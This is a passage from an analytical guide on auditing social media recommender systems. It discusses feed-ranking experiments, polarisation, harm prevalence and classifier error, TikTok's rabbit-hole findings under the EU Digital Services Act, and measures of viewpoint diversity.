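| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
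| Add News | Added reliable news from across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, an index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The index combined people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The average gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, from about 40, though this change narrowly missed significance on its own. People seem to have become warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own, which would count as less division without being more goodwill.

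People's reported experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering whether they had recently had meaningful connections, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Well-being didn't change, and neither did empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even the ranker that added news didn't improve people's scores on news questions. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

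The effect on polarisation is probably real but small, and the evidence for it is suggestive rather than strong. The pooled analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.034, which is larger than the one it found, and significant results from studies with low power tend to overstate the true effect. The p-value is about 0.02, while a strict correction for the ten main outcomes would require one below 0.005. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a reduction using a similar method.

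In the headline figures, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (roughly 11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (roughly 11%). Stray and colleagues present these as averages over all five rankers, but they are almost identical to the separate estimates for the first two rankers combined. A simple average of the table's five rows gives a fall of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. The directions are the same, but an auditor shouldn't quote the larger rise on X as typical of all five rankers.

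### Judging a mixed result

Suppose a platform had promised to reduce division, give people good experiences and protect their well-being. The pooled result would be less division, slightly worse experiences and no change in well-being. Combining these into one score would require someone to decide how much irritation is acceptable for a given drop in hostility. The auditor should report the three results separately and ask the platform which promise takes priority.

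The results for individual rankers are also more informative than the average. Add News and the ranker that down-ranked toxic posts reduced polarisation by almost the same amount, but only Add News clearly worsened people's experience. A platform that promised both less division and good experiences therefore couldn't cite Add News as proof that the two promises must conflict.

A ranker can do harm even when a test finds no significant change. Before the test, the auditor should therefore decide how large a loss on each promise would be acceptable. If the limit is 0.05 standard deviations, well-being passes, because its confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03. Experience under the ranker that lowered toxic posts doesn't quite pass. The estimated loss is only 0.016, but the interval extends to a loss of 0.053, so the auditor should record that row as undecided.

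### Switching X's ranking on and off

An experiment can also use a setting that the platform already offers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed, so the study could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off. The figures below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

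| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. It helps to explain this that people who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

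The results for switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They may have reacted differently from other users. Adjusting for differences such as age and education left the pattern unchanged, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the effect. About 15% of participants said they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time.

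The study offers one explanation for why an earlier set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on polarisation. Academics working with Meta ran the experiments during the 2020 US election. They gave some users chronological feeds and, in other tests, reduced reshared posts, removed political adverts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the last of these tests.

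If a ranking has already shaped whom people follow, a test that switches it off will miss much of its influence. But this can't fully explain the polarisation results, because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation even when they switched X's ranking on. A better explanation may be that the 2020 tests changed the order or source of posts, while Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw. A chronological feed removes friendly posts along with hostile ones, and like-minded sources can be civil.

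The platforms and years also differ. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who wrote, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". An auditor who cites the 2020 results as evidence that ranking is harmless should check whether those results rule out an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations. New users are the best people to test when measuring a ranking's full influence, because the ranking hasn't yet shaped which accounts they follow.

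### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A recommender learns from an experiment while the experiment is running, which can defeat the purpose of the change being tested. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign against late-night viewing on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

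The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group and total use was 2.2% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop:

1. The system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any.
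2. Because it rarely showed them, it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate.
3. The bonus put a celebrity video in front of these users, and some of them watched it.
4. The system treated this as evidence of interest and recommended more videos of related kinds.
5. The feed now suited these users better, so they stayed up later.

The bonus had ended by the fourth step, but the system retained what it had learned. An objective that rewards viewing cannot account for the video's message, which was to stop.

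Some of the evidence fits this account. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained a larger share of recommendations, and the gains lasted. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same. But celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only about 0.03 percentage points, from 2.03%, and the share for games, which gained the most, rose by about 0.15 points. Changes that small seem unlikely to have raised late-night use by 15% alone.

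Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, which would fit their finding that people watched a larger share of what it recommended. But they inferred what the model had learned from its output, and they can't fully rule out that the reminders worked as advertising. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign raised late-night use, but much weaker evidence of why.

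Counting only the reminders shown would have made the campaign look like a success. The auditor needs to measure the promised outcome, here less late-night use or more sleep, and keep measuring after the change ends. The auditor should also ask the platform whether responses to a safety feature enter the data that train its recommender. If they do, the platform could exclude those responses for a random half of users and see whether the effect disappears.

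### What these experiments leave out

**Network effects.** When only a few thousand people get a new ranking, their friends still see and share posts under the old one. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if everyone switched, because less polarised people share less polarising posts. That is plausible, but they can't test it with their design. The treatment can also affect the control group. In the sleep-reminder campaign, what people in the first group watched helped train a model that served everyone, which probably made the measured difference too small. An auditor could estimate these effects by changing the ranking for nobody in some towns, half the users in others and everyone in the rest.

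Creators have no reason to adapt to an experimental ranking that reaches only a tiny part of their audience. Stray and colleagues hope that a permanent change would encourage creators to make more constructive posts, but creators could also imitate whatever the software rewards. The team had to drop its measure of nuance because it mostly picked up longer comments. If a platform had adopted that measure, creators could easily have risen in the feed by padding what they wrote.

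Experiments that use browser extensions test only desktop use, because extensions can't alter phone apps. If someone does 60% of their scrolling on a phone, an extension changes only the other 40% of what they see. Changing the feed on both devices would have 2.5 times the effect if effects grow in proportion to exposure, but nobody has shown that they do. The figures on time spent are even less certain, because a fall in desktop use could be partly due to people switching to their phones.

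**Self-selected users.** Fewer than 4% of the people who started the Challenge's screening survey ended up in its sample, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. People dropped out of the control and treatment groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair, but people who agree to install a browser extension for a study may react differently from other users. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of otherwise eligible people because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds, so the average effect on all users of X would presumably be smaller. A platform can avoid both this problem and the desktop one by running the test itself on a random sample of all its users.

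### Does a better ranking prove that the objective is wrong?

If a different ranking serves a stated value better than the platform's own, this shows that the platform's objective is misspecified only when the platform promised that value and the different ranking doesn't break another promise.

Even then, the fault may lie in the platform's predictions and not in its objective. An auditor can tell these apart by calculating the objective from what users did during the experiment, instead of what the model predicted they would do. The invented app gives 1 point per minute watched, 2 per like and 5 per share. Here are possible averages per visit:

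| Ranking | Minutes | Likes | Shares | Points | Videos people were glad they watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 3 | 0.5 | 48.5 | 45% |
| Alternative, first possible result | 30 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 65% |
| Alternative, second possible result | 38 | 5 | 1 | 53 | 65% |

If the alternative feed serves people better but scores lower on the app's objective, that is evidence that the objective is misspecified. Perfect predictions wouldn't help, because the objective gives the worse feed a higher score. If the alternative serves people better and also scores higher, the app failed to find it because of poor predictions, poor retrieval or some later adjustment, and changing the weights might not fix that.

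This makes the Challenge's result on X harder to interpret. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation and increased time on X. If X was trying to maximise time, the result suggests that it was doing so badly, rather than that time was the wrong aim. On Facebook the same ranker reduced time, which is closer to what we would expect from a misspecified objective. But the researchers measured each person's polarisation across all three platforms together, and neither platform ranks by desktop minutes alone. Completing the test would require the weights used in 2024 and a full record of what users did.

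The auditor should also ask whether the platform could have used the better ranking. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since the Challenge's rankers returned a new order within half a second more than 95% of the time. The ranking might have won by luck, because the best of five rankers in one experiment will often do worse in the next, so the auditor should repeat the test with new users. Launch records may include stronger evidence, such as a similar ranking that served the stated value better but that the platform rejected because people spent less time on the platform.

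## Measure whether the system minimises harm

A platform that promises to keep users safe usually cites figures such as the number of videos it removed or the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. These figures can improve while the recommender continues to harm people. An auditor has to distinguish four quantities, illustrated below with one user of the invented video app.

| Quantity | Example | What the auditor compares it with |
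|---|---|---|
| Harmful content available | The app hosts 50,000 videos promoting extreme diets | What it would host under other rules or stricter enforcement |
| Exposure | The user sees 40 of them in a week | What the same user would have seen in a baseline feed |
| Harm suffered | The user starts skipping meals | How the user would have eaten without seeing the videos |
| Harm caused by the ranking | The user skips meals because the feed kept returning to diets | How the user would have fared under a named alternative ranking |

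The last column contains *counterfactuals*, which are situations that didn't happen. Nobody can observe the same person in both the actual and the counterfactual situation, so the auditor has to estimate the difference by comparing similar groups, preferably ones assigned at random.

Exposure to harmful content is a poor measure of harm. UCLA's *Adolescents' Encounters with Hate on Social Media* (2026) covers over 28,000 students in ten US states, 79% of whom had seen hate speech on social media in the previous month. When asked how they felt the last time they saw it, 30% chose "no emotion", 18% were upset and 13% were angry. Students who felt nothing may still have been harmed, since someone who has stopped reacting to hate speech may have come to accept it.

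Harm suffered on a platform may also have little to do with its ranking. A court exhibit from Instagram (2024) includes a user survey from summer 2021. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, 68.6% said it happened in private messages. A better feed wouldn't have stopped most of those messages, although account suggestions might have helped the senders find their targets.

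*Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why recommendations alone can't show what the ranking caused. What a user sees depends on the algorithm, the data that trained it and the user's own history. Someone who watches only dog videos, even when the app offers others, will have a narrow feed that suits them. The paper therefore proposes changing one input, such as the user's history, and seeing how the recommendations change.

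### Why averages hide harm

Meta's researchers asked teenagers whether Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, then looked at what they had seen there. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) reports that those who said yes saw over three times as much "eating disorder adjacent content". According to a Chinese-language summary by 段智恆, the study covered 1,149 teenagers, and this content made up 10.5% of what the 223 most affected saw, against 3.3% for teenagers without such feelings. If everyone outside the 223 saw about 3.3%, the overall average was 4.7%, which doesn't represent either group.

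*Prevalence* is the share of views that are of a given kind of harmful content, or the share of users who see it. Suppose 10,000 people each watch 1,000 videos a week, making 10 million views.

| How harmful views are spread | Prevalence by views | Prevalence by users | Harmful views per person in the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: everyone sees 1 | 0.10% | 100% | 1 |
| Concentrated: 100 people see 100 each | 0.10% | 1% | 100 |
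| Mixed: 100 people see 60 each, 4,000 see 1 | 0.10% | 41% | 60 |
| Mixed, after a ranking change: 100 people see 65 each, 500 see 1 | 0.07% | 6% | 65 |

The ranking change in the last row cuts the prevalence of harmful videos by 30% when measured by views and by 85% when measured by users. A company could truthfully announce both figures, even though the people who were already seeing the largest number of harmful videos now see more of them.

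An auditor should identify the most exposed 1% of users in one week and measure their exposure in the next. Some people have high exposure in any given week by chance, so using the same week for both steps would exaggerate how concentrated the exposure is.

Harm depends on the person, so the most exposed people aren't always the most harmed. The US National Eating Disorders Association's *Social Media Community Report* (2026) compares survey respondents who had been triggered by social media content with those who hadn't. The two groups spent almost the same time online, but the triggered group was twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid even when they tried. A daily time limit would reduce both groups' exposure without changing the kind of content either group saw.

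Experiments of ordinary size are also too small to reliably detect increases in rare harms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users needs hospital treatment for an eating disorder each year and a ranking raises that to 1.2 in 10,000. An auditor would need about 4.3 million users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The experiment would also have to run for a year, much longer than the usual launch test.

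An average can also hide more common harms. If a ranking lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in 1% of users and changes nothing for the rest, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 users per group. If auditors can identify in advance a tenth of users that includes everyone affected, the average within that tenth falls by 0.1 standard deviations, and about 1,570 users per group are enough. Auditors who want to find harm should therefore recruit people at risk, not only a general sample.

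### When most flagged items are harmless

Nobody can watch ten million videos, so platforms and auditors rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful items it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless items it leaves alone. Suppose 0.1% of views involve harmful videos, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would sort a million views as follows.

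| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Measured prevalence is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true figure. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmless views so outnumber harmful ones that only about 8% of the views it flags are harmful.

These false alarms also distort comparisons. If a ranked feed doubled true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, so an auditor would report amplification of 8% instead of 100%. The share of users exposed to harmful content becomes meaningless, because the classifier will flag about ten of every 1,000 harmless videos a person watches, and nearly everyone will count as exposed.

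The auditor can correct prevalence by views with

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

where $q$ is the flagged share, $Se$ the sensitivity, $Sp$ the specificity and $\hat\pi$ the estimated true prevalence. In the example this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is right.

But the correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. If it were 98.9% instead of 99%, the same flags would give an estimate slightly below zero. If it were 99.1%, the estimate would be 0.21%, twice the true figure. The 95% margin of error is roughly

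$$\frac{1.96}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0} + \frac{\hat\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1}}$$

$N$ is the number of views classified, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items that people checked by hand to measure the classifier's accuracy. With a million views, 10,000 harmless items and 200 harmful ones, the margin is 0.22 percentage points, on an estimate of 0.1%. Nearly all of that margin comes from the middle term, and reducing the term's contribution to 0.02 points would require checking about 1.2 million harmless items. An auditor shouldn't use the specificity from the developer's own test either, since videos that reach the top of a feed may be harder to classify than those in the test.

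Having people review random samples of flagged and unflagged views, and estimating prevalence from those, is usually cheaper. A thousand flagged views would contain about 83 harmful ones, which is enough for a fair estimate. Prevalence is harder to estimate among unflagged views, because only about 1 in 9,900 is harmful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to guide the random sampling and a language model to label the sample. The system produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. This kind of sampling generally gives items that look risky a higher chance of selection and then a lower weight in the total. The language model makes mistakes too, so the auditor still needs people to check some of its labels.

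### Harm from sequences

Most harm scores apply to one item at a time, but some harm comes from repetition. Suppose the invented app gives each diet video a harm score of 0.02, far too low to trigger any action, but each further diet video a person watches in a week does more damage than the last, so the real harm of the $k$th is $0.02k$. If ten people each watch five videos in a week, the total harm is 3.0. If one person watches all fifty, it is 25.5. The item scores add up to 1.0 in both cases.

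An internal TikTok review gives a real example of such exposure. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) summarises press reports of the review, which examined 7,563 videos that 16-year-old Chase Nasca viewed in the two weeks before he died by suicide in February 2022. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. Even if TikTok had removed every video that broke its rules, at least about 4,700 videos with these themes would have remained. These figures can't establish what caused his death.

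TikTok already had a safeguard meant to break up such runs of videos. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok withheld it from 10% of US users, about 15 million people, partly to measure how it affected the number of daily users. Nasca was in that group. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". The senators have asked for the results in both groups, which should show how far the safeguard reduced repetition. A control group of 15 million would be large enough to detect a change in a rare medical outcome, if anyone could link the accounts to health records.

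Auditors who ask platforms for holdouts need to take this case seriously, because withholding a safety feature may seriously harm people, while withholding a quality filter does them little harm. The platform can exclude minors and people at known risk from the holdout, and end the test for anyone whose exposure passes a set level. It can also introduce the feature to everyone in random order over a few weeks, which allows a short comparison and leaves nobody unprotected for long.

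An auditor can measure repetition directly by recording the largest share that one theme takes up in any 100 consecutive videos, and how long the theme persists after the user tries to escape it. To measure persistence, the auditor can apply Akpinar and colleagues' idea to pairs of test accounts. Both accounts watch diet videos for a week, and then one presses "not interested" on every diet video while the other keeps watching them. If the theme falls from 40% to 10% of the feed the next day for the account that pressed the button, but is back at 35% a week later, the button works only briefly.

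### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission has made two sets of preliminary findings relevant to this kind of harm, both under the Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35).

The European Commission (2026), in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, published the first on 6 February. It concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos rewards people for scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode", which may weaken self-control. It found that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that TikTok's mitigation measures fell short because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls required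 time and skill from parents. Daher (2026), in *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*, reports that TikTok called these findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

The second, on 6 November, concerned sequences of videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of video brings more of the same, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok didn't properly assess this effect, and that its attempts to diversify the feed don't reduce repetition enough. It says pressing "not interested" may not be enough either, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over that choice. It wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls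 easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the full press release.

TikTok rejected these findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In November 2026 both sets of findings were still preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file on the second set and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

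*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. Testing without it is a reasonable way to show that a feed repeats a theme or that a button stops working. It is less clearly enough to support the claim about viewing time, which concerns the ranking objective, though the investigators also had internal documents. Outsiders can't yet repeat the tests because the investigators are keeping their methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

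Outsiders can use TikTok's own risk report for 2025 to check part of the Commission's case. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok acknowledges the risk of repeated exposure and uses "dispersion" models to break up similar videos, but doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", citing removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion is for videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether it works. This supports the Commission's finding on risk assessment, whether or not TikTok harms users' health.

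### Four proxies for harm

**Reports and blocks** are easy to collect, and X and other platforms already predict them, but very few bad experiences lead to one. Arturo Bejar, who led safety work at Facebook for years and later consulted for Instagram, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report the content and 102 would get it removed.

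The number of reports also depends on the reporting tool. When Facebook redesigned its reporting form with teenagers' help, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%. A fall in reports could therefore mean less harm or a worse form. Predicted reports are least reliable as a measure of harm when the harm comes from a sequence of posts, because someone absorbed in sad videos keeps watching them rather than reporting them.

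Instagram's 2021 survey of users' bad experiences is one of the largest whose results are public. It reached almost 240,000 users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) is a smaller, independent survey that follows a representative panel of US adults and began with 1,965 people. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* gives its results up to January 2025.

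| Survey | Period asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, all ages | 7 days | 51.6% had at least one of five problems |
| Instagram, aged 13 to 15 | 7 days | 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts |
| Instagram, aged 13 to 15 | 7 days | 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys were targets of bullying |
| Neely index, X users | 28 days | 33% saw content they considered bad for the world |
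| Neely index, Facebook users | 28 days | 25% saw content they considered bad for the world |

Instagram asked each person about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, so the share who had any of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%. But the list included seeing too many adverts and the app crashing, so the figure isn't the share of users whom Instagram harmed. Bejar's 51% probably comes from the same survey, which would partly explain why so few people reported any content.

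Self-reported surveys can be wrong about how common a harm is. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has called them "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in a week, then revised it to 13%. But most such errors cancel out when researchers compare two random groups' answers to the same question. Instagram made this comparison in 2021 by also surveying a holdout group that hadn't received its well-being team's recent changes. Users with the changes were less likely to say that violent or disturbing images had bothered them, and more likely to worry about their data. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. The Neely panel can't detect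 differences that small, because its margin of error for changes on Instagram is about 4 points.

A survey should ask about benefits too. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) points out that, on all twelve issues in one study, teenage boys with problems such as loneliness or anxiety more often said Instagram helped than hurt. That is relevant to a promise to improve lives overall, but it doesn't show that the system minimises harm, because one boy's relief doesn't help another whose anxiety got worse.

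A classifier can score every view, but it finds only what its developers built it to detect. The body-image posts in Meta's study of teenagers didn't break Instagram's rules, so a classifier for rule-breaking would have missed them. Bejar says that well over 90% of the issues people reported on Facebook broke no rule. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

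Clinical outcomes such as diagnoses and hospital admissions are closest to what people mean by harm, but they are rare, slow to appear and have many causes, and platforms don't hold the records. A practical compromise is to give volunteers in a ranking experiment a standard questionnaire on depression or disordered eating several times over a year, and ask permission to consult their medical records later.

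An auditor with a limited budget should probably start by measuring exposure among people at risk and surveying randomly assigned groups, and use reports to flag possible problems rather than to measure harm.

### Penalties and limits

Taken literally, minimising harm would mean showing nobody anything, so the promise has to mean keeping harm low while the feed remains useful. A platform can write that into its ranking in two ways:

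$$\text{Penalty: maximise } \sum_i (e_i - \lambda h_i)$$

$$\text{Limit: maximise } \sum_i e_i \text{ while keeping } \sum_i h_i \le c$$

Here $e_i$ is the engagement score of item $i$ in a user's feed, $h_i$ is its predicted harm, $\lambda$ is the weight on harm and $c$ is the most harm the platform will allow in that feed.

A penalty for harm sets how much viewing time is enough to outweigh it. The invented app gives 1 point per minute watched, so if $\lambda$ is 10, ten minutes of viewing offset one harmed viewer. A video with a 20% chance of harming the viewer loses 2 points. If the viewer would watch it for 8 minutes, it scores 6 and beats a harmless video that they would watch for 5. If its creator makes it more gripping, its score rises further, although it is no safer. Under a limit on harm, making the video more gripping wouldn't allow it to cause more harm.

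A suitable penalty would usually give any one user on any one day about the same feed as a limit would, but the penalty would have to differ between users and change as new videos arrived. With a single $\lambda$ for everyone, the people who engage most with harmful videos are shown the most of them, and those may well be the people at greatest risk.

Limits have their own problems. If only 8% of flagged videos are harmful, a strict limit on flagged videos will mostly hide harmless ones, perhaps including those that help people recover from an eating disorder. A limit on the average across all users would still allow 100 people to see 100 harmful videos each, and a limit on single items would ignore repetition. A limit per user and per theme over a week or so makes more sense for severe or irreversible harm. A penalty is fine for annoyance, since people may accept some irritation to see a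 video they want.

An auditor should ask who chose the penalty and convert the penalty into minutes of viewing. For a limit, the auditor should ask for the number, how often feeds reach it and how many users exceed it. TikTok's published account of its dispersion models doesn't give such a number, so nobody outside the company can test whether TikTok keeps to it. A law can also restrict the signals a platform uses instead of the harm. According to Martin, the EU's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could obey that rule and still show a child hundreds of diet videos.

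### The objection that causation is too uncertain

A company can reply that nobody has shown its feed damages anyone's health, so nobody can say it failed to minimise the damage. The evidence is indeed uncertain. The analyses that Lerman cites consistently associate heavier use of digital platforms with poor mental health, but an association alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Meta's researchers stressed that their study didn't show Instagram making teenagers feel worse, since some may have looked for the content because they already felt bad. In 2026 a US court case ended with Meta and YouTube found negligent over one woman's social media addiction, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026), but that verdict doesn't give an estimate of the effect on users in general.

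The objection rules out a claim such as "this ranking raised depression among teenagers by 5%", which almost no auditor could support. It is much weaker against a claim about exposure. For a ranking to affect people's health, it has to change what they see, and what they see has to affect their health. An experiment lasting a few weeks can settle whether the first step happens. TikTok can run one to find out whether its dispersion models reduce repetition, and it doesn't need a theory of depression to do so.

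An auditor can also check whether a company measured harm properly, as the Commission did when it objected that TikTok had disregarded night-time use by minors. That objection would stand even if night-time use turned out to be harmless, because TikTok couldn't have known that without looking. The auditor can ask:

- whether the company named the people at risk and how its ranking might harm them
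- whether its measures could have detected harm among the most exposed and the most vulnerable
- whether the evidence for each safeguard concerns what that safeguard is meant to change
- whether it ran an experiment to separate the effect of the ranking from users' own choices, or explained why it couldn't do so safely
- whether it acted on the results, or recorded why it didn't

A company could measure everything carefully and still do harm, so passing these checks isn't evidence that a feed is safe. Critics could also keep demanding more studies. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how much measurement is enough, requiring more where the possible harm is severe, and should judge the company's measurement separately from users' exposure to harm.

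Suppose the invented app tests a ranking that halves the number of diet videos shown to people with a history of eating disorders and lowers total watch time by 1%. The app keeps the old ranking and gives watch time as its only recorded reason. The auditor can conclude that the app chose to show twice as many diet videos to people it knew were at risk in order to avoid losing 1% of watch time, even if nobody learns how many of them the videos made ill.

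## Measure whether the feed serves a plurality of people and views

Nearly everyone would prefer less harm, but a feed can show too many views as well as too few, and a change that suits one group can fail another. When a platform promises a feed for everyone or a range of perspectives, the auditor first has to find out what kind of plurality the platform means.

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library for *Diversity of What?*. The interviewees meant very different things by "diversity", even though all three organisations were public service bodies building or considering recommenders. The researchers think a standard definition is unlikely and want each organisation to explain what it means by the word. They warn that the definition may otherwise depend on whatever data is easiest to count.

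| What the platform may mean | How a feed could fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics | Forty football videos in a row | Entropy, or distance within the list |
| Balance of viewpoints | One side of a tax debate gets nearly every place | Divergence from a target |
| Exposure to minority voices | Housing news quotes ministers but never tenants | Divergence from a target |
| Approval across divided groups | Every political post delights one party and repels the other | Bridging score |
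| Fair reach for creators | The same joke spreads from one account and disappears from another | Exposure of matched posts |
| Ranking by each user's own values | Someone who cares about nature mostly sees luxury watches | Match between the user's values and the feed |

### Four measures

*Entropy* measures how evenly a feed is spread over a set of categories:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the feed in category $k$. Entropy is 0 if every item belongs to one category, 1 bit if the feed is split equally between two, and 2 bits if it is split equally among four. It treats every pair of categories as equally different, so a feed split equally between football and rugby scores the same as one split equally between football and politics.

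*Intra-list distance* avoids that problem by averaging the difference between every pair of items:

$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

The feed has $n$ items, and $d(i,j)$ is the difference between items $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. Developers often calculate $d$ by comparing the words in two texts, so two articles that argue opposite sides of the same tax proposal could have a $d$ close to 0. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls measures like these "descriptive" and contrasts them with "normative" measures, which are tied to a social goal such as including more voices.

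*Divergence from a target* is a normative measure. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, compare the mix of items in a news feed, $Q$, with a chosen mix, $P$:

$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H(M) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

This is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the feed matches the target exactly and 1 if the two share no categories.

*Bridging* means ranking that favours content approved by people who usually disagree. A simple *bridging score* for a post is the approval rate in whichever group likes it least. If 70% of one party and 40% of the other approve of a post, it scores 40%.

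### Three feeds

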